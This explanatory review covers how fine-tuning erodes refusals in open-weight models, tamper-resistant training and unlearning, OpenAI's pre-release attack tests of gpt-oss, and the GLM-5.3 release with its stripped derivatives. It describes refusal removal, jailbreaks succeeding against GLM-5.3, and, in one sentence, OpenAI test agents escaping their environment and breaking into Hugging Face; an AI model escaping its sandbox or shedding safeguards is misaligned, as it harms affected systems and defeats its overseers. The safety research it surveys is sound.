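Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but the download links in their paper lead to the base versions. If they used those, much of what they measured was base models learning to follow instructions rather than assistants losing their refusals. Their finding that the scores are unstable holds either way.

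### 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, using eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned each model on five harmless datasets with three seeds, making 120 runs, each of which trained an adapter on 1,600 examples. In another 18 runs, they trained all the weights of two of the models on three of the datasets.

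Every model was tested on 288 harmful requests. Refusal counted as weakened if the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 runs.

| Starting model | Complied before | Runs that weakened refusal | Complied after those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
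| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights trained | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 54–84% |
| Qwen3 8B, all weights trained | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 41–71% |

How much fine-tuning weakened refusal depended heavily on the kind of data. In the adapter runs on the seven models other than Qwen3 30B-A3B, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, where the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a narrow technical dataset that was safe for one model will be safe for another.

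Chance also affected these results. Runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. For 4 of the 40 model-dataset pairs, only some runs crossed the 10-point line.

Fine-tuning on very small datasets can also make a model less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on as few as 100 Alpaca examples. They started from the released chat model and from two versions that they had first given extra refusal training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely, averaged over two seeds.

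| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, adapter | 5,000 examples, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| plus 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| plus about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The 256 extra safety examples made the model look perfectly safe before fine-tuning but left it less safe than the released version afterwards. A good score on a safety test is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will keep its refusals after fine-tuning.

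General ability also fell sharply in the released model, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss as mild. When they trained all the weights on 100 examples, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who saw such results would probably change the settings and start again. The adapter runs hardly changed the MMLU score, so they are a better guide to the damage careful developers might cause without noticing.

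### What changes inside the model

In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. The model might lose what it learned in safety training, or training it to be helpful might conflict with its training to be harmless. If the model had lost the ability to recognize harmful requests, its internal activity should no longer distinguish them from harmless ones.

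Cao and colleagues tested this with probes on the models' internal activity. They trained the probes on each original chat model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They took readings at two positions. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the chat format before the reply, where the model computes the first token of its answer. At each position they calculated how far apart the probe's scores for the two kinds of request were:

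d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless ones) / spread of the scores

At the end of the request, all 138 fine-tuned models kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Just before the reply, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, while the others kept 87%. The gap between the average scores for the two kinds of request had shrunk to 0.53 of its original size, and the scores had spread out by a factor of 1.30. Across all the models, those whose compliance had risen more tended to keep less separation at this position (rank correlation −0.87).

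So the models could apparently still detect that a request was harmful but were less likely to refuse it. This fits the earlier finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. It does not establish what causes the weaker refusals, because the change just before the reply may accompany them without causing them, and a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The requests were also easy for the probes to tell apart, because the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request.

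Guo and colleagues likewise argue that fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. They measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the weights. For a block of weights, let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of refusing request i, which means the list of its rates of change with respect to each weight. They calculated

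F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and took the largest eigenvalue of F, which gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer. For a set of science questions it rose only 1.2-fold. Refusals had thus become far more sensitive than scientific knowledge to further small changes.

They also copied the safe model's internal activity after its last layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But a model computes its next token directly from that activity, so copying it would restore nearly all of the preference no matter which layer caused the problem. Cao and colleagues saw the two groups of models diverge much earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. There is fairly good evidence for a broken link, but only weak evidence that the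 break is in the last layer.

Another proposed cause is that a few unusual examples account for most of the loss of safety, because the updates they produce conflict with the model's safety training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, by one measure, and on 100 random ones. For the version of Llama with 256 extra safety examples, unsafe answers rose to 54% with the low-conflict examples and 83% with the random ones, so choosing the data carefully may reduce the loss but doesn't prevent it. When a different measure of conflict was used, the low-conflict examples reduced the safety of the version with 10,000 safety examples more than random ones did.

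Fraser and colleagues approached the question from another side. They had the Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on those. This did far less damage than training on the original answers, and they concluded that the newness of the content was responsible, not the process of fine-tuning. There is a simpler explanation. If a model samples answers y with probability p(y), the average training signal from those answers is

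Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, a model's own answers initially give it almost no reason to change at all. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of new content from the effect of changing the weights more.

None of these explanations accounts for all the differences between datasets. General instructions may do more harm than exam questions because they teach a model to start answering whatever anyone asks. But the coding instructions were narrow and still weakened refusal in most runs. It is also unclear why mathematics problems affected OLMo 2 so differently from the other models.

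### Cheap repairs

Developers can mix safety examples into their fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, and it helped only partly. Without safety examples, 31.8% of the fine-tuned model's replies received the worst rating. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples lowered this to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning.

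Adding safety examples after the fine-tuning seems to work better. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring unsafe answers back to zero, and after fine-tuning on 5,000 they needed 50. The models' other abilities mostly held steady, although one version of Llama lost 10.6 points on a reading test. A model that refuses everything would also give no unsafe answers, so developers who use this method should check that the model still answers harmless requests.

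The small number of examples needed is further evidence that the fine-tuned models had not forgotten much. Guo and colleagues also started one fine-tuned model's replies with a short apology, without changing its weights, and its unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1%.

A repair can also work directly on the weights. If s is a change in the weights associated with safer behaviour, a developer can add a fraction α of it to the fine-tuned model:

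θ_repaired = θ_tuned + α · s

In an example from *SafeTune* (2026), fine-tuning a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors cut its refusals of harmful requests from 87.0% to 57.5%. With α at 0.2, the repair took about three seconds and raised refusals to 72.0%, while the model's score on medical questions fell only from 50.6% to 50.0%. At full strength, the same kind of repair cut refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. The repair can therefore make a model both less safe and less useful, so a developer has to test several values of α. *SafeTune* reports better results from a method that adjusts each layer separately.

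Specialising a model does not always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several published medical models with their parent models. Safety declined in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but consistently improved in UltraMedical.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service can apply repairs and checks by default. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, the model became less willing to carry out harmful instructions, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards. Nobody applies such safeguards automatically when a person fine-tunes a downloaded model. Cao and colleagues suggest that people who do this use the original model's probe as a check that takes little compute. The probe needs only one reading per request, with no answers to generate or judge, and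 it ranks the fine-tunes of one model fairly well by how much of their tendency to refuse they lost.

### Tamper resistance

These repairs depend on a developer who wants the model to be safe. Other people may try to remove its safeguards, and tamper resistance is the amount of data, computing and skill they would need to undo a safeguard in the weights. Someone with enough of all three can undo any safeguard, so a useful claim of tamper resistance includes a limit on the attacker's resources and a threshold that a harmful skill stays below within that limit.

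Let B be a budget of data, training steps and computing, and let A(B) be every modification that fits within it. If S measures the harmful skill and τ is the threshold, the claim is

S(a(θ)) ≤ τ for every modification a in A(B)

Researchers might claim, for example, that a model scores below 40% on a virology exam after any 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 10 million tokens. One successful attack within those limits disproves the claim. Failed attacks support it only weakly, because nobody can try every modification. Published claims therefore tend to become narrower as more people test them.

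A safeguard also has to resist enough fine-tuning to matter. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to be a real barrier.

#### Tamper-resistant training

One approach is to rehearse the attack during training. Tamirisa and colleagues published a well-known version in 2025 called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how it works:

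1. The training software simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning on the current model.
2. It measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. It adjusts the weights from before the attack, so that the same attack would leave the model safer.
4. In the same update, it keeps the model's predictions and internal activity on harmless text close to the original.

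Training repeats these steps hundreds of times with different simulated attacks. If H is the harmfulness after an attack and K the damage to ordinary abilities, the quantity it minimises is

L(θ) = average over attacks of H(attack(θ)) + λ K(θ)

where λ sets how much weight ordinary abilities receive.

A second method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_o the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. A small step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights by −η g_h, where η is the step size, and this changes the ordinary loss by about

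−η (g_o · g_h)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful-answer loss and the ordinary loss point in opposite directions. Their dot product is then negative, so an attacker who trains the model to give harmful answers also raises its ordinary loss and makes it worse at other tasks.

Neither method covers everything an attacker can do. TAR prepares the model for the attacks simulated during training, and SEAM's calculation holds only for small steps near the current weights.

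#### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to take knowledge out of a model that has already learned it. The developer collects text on the forbidden subject and other text whose contents the model should keep. Training then makes the model worse at the first while holding its performance on the second steady. If ℓ_f is the loss on the forbidden text and ℓ_k the loss on the text to keep, one simple form minimises

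L = −log ℓ_f + λ ℓ_k

Lowering L raises ℓ_f, so the model becomes worse at predicting the forbidden text. The logarithm limits this by making the push on the weights proportional to 1/ℓ_f, so when the loss has risen from 1 to 5, the push is a fifth as strong. SEAM includes such a term. Other methods delete selected weights or add noise to the model's internal activity.

After unlearning, the model does badly on questions about the subject, either because the information is gone from the weights or because the model has learned not to express it. The training objective rewards both outcomes equally, and hiding the information may require a smaller change to the weights than erasing it.

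#### How the claims have held up

Casper and colleagues compared designers' reports on these defences with other researchers' findings. Designers often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Outside testers have consistently undone current unlearning and safety training within dozens of training steps, and the strongest resistance they have confirmed lasted several hundred steps.

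Some of that gap comes from comparing steps with examples. One step usually covers a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples in batches of 32 take only about 312 steps. But much of the gap is real, since methods designed to resist tampering also failed when other people tested them, sometimes just because the testers changed the attacker's settings. The methods that withstood repeated fine-tuning tended to make the model lose a lot of general knowledge and fluency.

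Kuo and colleagues retested TAR and SEAM in 2026 and found that both gave much less protection than their low initial rates of harmful answers suggested. As of 2026, tamper-resistant training after pretraining can raise the effort needed to misuse an open-weight model, but no outside test has shown it stopping a determined person. Nobody has compared all the main types of method under the same conditions. Casper and colleagues suggest applying these methods for longer or during pretraining, as *DETER* has begun to do, but they also say that post-training may be unable to remove some knowledge.

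### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

The most durable protection so far comes from keeping a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data. The filtered Deep Ignorance models still scored below the unfiltered one on that subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, far more steps than outside testers have confirmed that any method applied after pretraining can withstand.

A rough calculation suggests why removing a refusal is easier than teaching a model something it never learned. Making an outcome with probability p almost certain takes about −log₂ p bits of information. Suppose a model knows a dangerous procedure but answers questions about it only 0.2% of the time and otherwise refuses. Making it answer reliably takes about 9 bits. Now suppose a second model never learned the procedure, which has 20 independent details with 10 equally plausible values each. Its chance of guessing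 them all is 1 in 10²⁰, so supplying them takes about 66 bits.

The effect of those bits matters more than their number. Answering instead of refusing is much the same change for every request, so a model that learns it from a few examples can apply it to thousands of others. The 66 bits, however, restore only one procedure. Restoring a hundred unrelated procedures would take a hundred times as many bits, and somebody would have to find text containing the right details for each. Real fine-tuning uses far more data than this calculation implies, but the difference between the two cases remains.

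Unlearning may erase knowledge from a model's weights or only hide it. Testers can find out which by training the model a little on one part of the unlearned subject. If the knowledge is still in the weights, other parts that were not in the training text may also return. If it was erased, the model regains only what the text contained.

The advantage holds only if the filtering is thorough. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that for gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text but reduced several biology datasets by only about half. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. Filtering reportedly failed here, but this is weak evidence against it, because a model that reads a fact five times instead of ten may still learn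 it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how many harmful requests the released version refuses. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, argue that this measures the wrong model, since a determined attacker would modify the released version first. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they therefore made and tested harmful derivatives of the larger version, gpt-oss-120b.

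OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained derivatives that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology or in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions for the test. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

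The researchers compared the derivatives with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below "High". For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals.

Refusal rates can mislead, as one of the biology tests shows. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The modified version scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. On four outside tests run with the organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

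Further training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking skills. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising ideas, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking challenges.

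OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model might add slightly to biological risk, and their results contributed to the decision to release it.

The researchers acknowledge most of the comparison's weaknesses. They did not train the rival open models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they understated what an attacker could already do with those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little. Other choices weaken that conclusion. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out, so a better-prepared attacker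 might get more out of gpt-oss.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, so METR could not propose slower or more ambitious tests. OpenAI published lists of the recommendations it followed and those it did not.

A broader criticism of comparing new models with existing ones is that if every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the risk can gradually reach a level that nobody would have accepted in a single step. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the European think tank CFG, objects that the decision to release rests on the developer's judgment alone, with no shared standard. Hundreds of copies of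 gpt-oss with the refusals removed have since appeared.

Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. The result also covers only what attackers could do in August 2025. The published weights stay the same, but the data, tools and training methods for modifying them keep improving.

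## Why developers lose control of derivatives after open release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't filter, monitor or recall the copies that other people hold. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (mid-2026) concludes that publishing a model with dangerous abilities "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

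### The argument from irreversibility

The case for that conclusion has five premises:

1. Anyone who has the weights can copy them without limit.
2. Modifying a model costs far less than training it.
3. Whoever runs a copy can leave out the safeguards around the model.
4. The developer can't see how people use the copies.
5. The developer can't force an update onto the copies.

If all five premises hold, the developer can't prevent, notice or correct a harmful derivative, and the release is the last decision the developer fully controls. Each premise is broadly true but has exceptions.

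#### Copies, hardware and hubs

Weights are ordinary files, so copying them requires only storage and bandwidth, but running them can be much more expensive. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model from August 2026, has 753 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 753 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a processor that data centres use for such models, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least six of them.

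Few people own that much hardware, but anyone can rent it. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the previous version, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. At advertised prices, one attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. On average, neither model completed all 32 steps, but these prices would not deter a criminal group.

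The need for hardware pushes many users towards companies that run open models for customers. These companies can refuse to serve a particular derivative or cut off an abusive customer, so they have some of the control that the developer gave up, but only over people who choose to use their services.

Distribution is also concentrated, since most people get weights from Hugging Face, where a few groups that repackage models account for a large share of downloads. If the site deletes a model, casual users may never find another copy. But people who already have the files can upload them elsewhere or share them privately, so deletion slows the spread but doesn't reverse it.

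#### Cheap changes and missing filters

Removing refusals from a published model can cost tens of dollars, while Ai2's first 32B Think model cost an estimated $2.75 million to train. Some methods need no further training. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal activity could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made models much more likely to answer.

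Adding a new ability is harder. OpenAI's researchers barely improved gpt-oss's hacking skills when they tried to build a harmful version. Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3's hacking skills through post-training, but this took more simulated workspaces than its developers could build themselves, so they had AI agents build them. A cheaply made derivative will therefore usually have about the same abilities as its parent but refuse fewer requests.

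The safeguards around a model are even easier to remove, because someone running their own copy can simply leave them out. People misuse hosted models too, though. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using its hosted models for attacks. Weights that a company meant to keep private can also leak, as Mistral's Miqu-70B did.

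Hosted access is therefore no guarantee against misuse, but the host can at least respond to it, unless the weights have leaked.

#### Private use and optional updates

Private AI agents are useful to attackers because no AI company would be watching the traffic. Saxe expects criminals to manage teams of these agents through every stage of a break-in, from entering a network to spreading across it.

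The developer can still learn a little about how the model is used. Hubs publish download counts, hosting companies see their own traffic, and investigators sometimes find out which tools an attacker used. But a download count doesn't show whether the user is a hospital or a criminal, and the hospital may have chosen an open model so that patient records never leave its building.

Many users adopt updates voluntarily. The rapid shift from Meta's models to Qwen as the base for new derivatives suggests that people who build on open models readily move to better ones. A developer who publishes a safer version can expect many of its users to switch to it.

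People who want a model's unsafe behaviour have a reason to keep using an older version after a safer one is released. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from 2022, is a clear example. Its makers removed most sexual images from the training data of version 2, and users who wanted to make such images kept using version 1.5. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory recommended that sites stop distributing versions of 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway, the company that had published 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in 2024, but other users uploaded copies there again.

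After an open release, the developer keeps some influence over ordinary users, model hubs and hosting companies, but loses it over people trying to avoid its safeguards. Whether the release does more harm than good also depends on what the model can do, what people could already do without it, and how much others gain from having it.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights.

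Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but was surprised by how well it could exploit them. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model shares a base model with GLM-5.2, that all of the improvement came from post-training, and that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, and Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos 5, scored 78.0%. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

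Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It gave selected partners access first and said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Most of these measures depend on Z.ai's servers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

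#### What outside testers found

The weights of GLM-5.3 were available by early September. On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had already shown the limits of Z.ai's refusal training in the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop attacks without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI had not changed the model's weights, so it treated these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

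On 29 September, Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. In a separate set of tests, the researchers removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions, and it complied with every harmful request.

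In a test of attacks on web browsers through known flaws, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If the attempts were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about ten, so the test does not show which model is better at this. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier and had let only trusted defenders use it.

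Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of open models. It also chose to compare GLM-5.3 with an older model. On Z.ai's own timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and the newer Mythos 5 completed 247.

The security company Irregular came to a similar view of the model's ability after running the released checkpoint on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model moved from one compromised application to internal services and coordinated its work across several machines.

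A separate test by Irregular gives a reason to discount some of the scores for finding flaws. The researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model's memory of the original code had helped it, but an attacker looking for an unknown flaw would not have that help.

In these tests, the published model helped with most requests. Restricting sensitive functions to verified users could work only while Z.ai ran the model.

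### What the hub removed and what it left

Modified versions of GLM-5.3 soon appeared on Hugging Face. In early October the site took down one that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* on 11 November that the same uploader still had several others on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. The uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader advertised a GLM-5.3 derivative for offensive work and claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware.

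Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't clearly fall under that ban, because its maker may have had another purpose. The developer of one refusal-removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

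If the site judges models only by how uploaders advertise them, uploaders will mainly learn to write different descriptions for what could be the same weights. Judging models by what they can do would be more consistent, but the site would have to test them and decide how much hacking ability is too much for a model with no refusals.

In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, well under 1% of its models. This count is a poor measure of the danger, because a single capable derivative could matter more than thousands of weak ones. The count can include many copies of one derivative and small models of little use to an attacker, and it leaves out any model whose uploader didn't tag it.

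Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering finished models to everyone. He seems right, because moderation can keep ready-made models away from people who lack the skill or patience to make one, though it does little to stop a skilled group. Moderation also takes much less effort than trying to make the weights resist modification.

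### Attacks so far and marginal risk

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that people were more alarmed than the evidence justified. By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

His observation is a fair reply to anyone who expected a wave of attacks within days, but it's weaker evidence about the longer term. Tracing an attack to the model is difficult because the prompts and replies stay on the attacker's machines. Suppose that, if serious attacks with the model were under way, there was a 20% chance of someone publicly tracing one to it within the first five weeks. If no attack had been traced by then, a person who started with a 50% estimate that such attacks were under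 way should lower it only to about 44%.

There is evidence that attackers use open AI systems. Axios reported that in August, before Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights, the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The Irregular results and the derivatives advertised in November for use in attacks came after Lambert wrote. They show that the ability and the supply exist, but not how much damage the model has caused.

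#### Compared with what?

**Marginal risk** is the additional harm that a release causes, beyond what people could do anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues centred their 2024 framework for judging open models on marginal risk, the risk a model's release adds beyond what would exist without it. That baseline has to include web searches, hosted models, other open models and whatever would have appeared soon afterwards. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails adds little risk if a dozen downloadable models already do so.

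OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss added little in biology because an existing open model did about as well on most of the tests. That argument is harder to make for GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3, another leading open model, scored 32.2%. Some reassuring evidence about open models also predates GLM-5.3. In July, US and British government testers found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. With their safeguards off, the most capable hosted models achieved it on an average of 20.

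But other developers will probably catch up. AISI found that the leading open models it tested in 2026 performed about as well at cyber tasks as hosted models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer think such abilities can be limited to well-meaning users. If they are right, the marginal risk of one release is mostly that the danger arrives earlier.

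Arriving earlier matters if defenders use the time. Suppose they fix flaws fast enough to halve the harm that a given level of hacking ability can do every six months. If a release comes d months later than it otherwise would, the total harm that follows is multiplied by

2^(−d/6)

Suppose that a six-month delay would halve the harm, a figure invented for illustration. A two-week delay, like Z.ai's, would then reduce it by about 6%. Neither delay would reduce the harm if nobody repaired anything in the meantime. But Fasano and colleagues report that organised defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

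#### The benefits of open weights

Defenders also use open models, sometimes because hosted ones refuse to help. In July, OpenAI's test agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It argues that small security teams and volunteer open-source maintainers should have such tools too, not only the organisations an AI company selects.

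AISI lists other advantages of open models. An organisation can run one without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular task and pay only for computing. Researchers can study a model's internal activity, which some kinds of safety research require. Without published weights, outsiders could not have done many of the experiments on refusals, subliminal learning and pretraining data.

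Developers can't recall downloaded weights, even harmful ones, but this also benefits some users. A company that builds on downloaded weights knows that the developer can't change or withdraw the copy it uses. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, customers lost access within days. People who have downloaded a model can't lose access this way.

Neither side has a good measure of the total. Vulnerability counts don't show how many flaws an attacker would have used, and attack counts leave out the attacks that defenders prevented. For text models, the evidence supports the view that open models with strong hacking skills pose a rising risk, but it doesn't yet show how much harm results.

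### Abuse with image-model derivatives

The harm is much better documented for image generators than for language models. A fake sexual image of a real person is itself the harm, so researchers don't have to trace a long chain of events from a model's answer to an attack. People who build derivatives to make such images have also often published them under the names of the people depicted.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford studied public model collections, including Hugging Face and the image-model site Civitai. They found nearly 35,000 downloadable derivatives for making images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since late 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of them. The people depicted ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

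Many were adapters, which could be made with as few as 20 photographs of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The base models were Stable Diffusion and Flux, another family of image models. Their developers had already done the expensive work of training a model to produce realistic people.

These figures cover models and downloads, so they don't show how many images people made or how many were sexual. Many of the descriptions, however, indicated that the models were meant for making sexual images. In June 2026 the news site Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior US political figures.

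Offenders also use image models to produce child sexual abuse material. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove such material, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 they thought most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then generate images offline, where nobody could detect them.

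A hosted image generator can do similar damage if its owner allows it. In January 2026, users of X got its chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real people on a large scale. After a public outcry, the company restricted the feature. Sites can stop distributing a derivative of Stable Diffusion, but nobody can restrict the copies already on people's computers.

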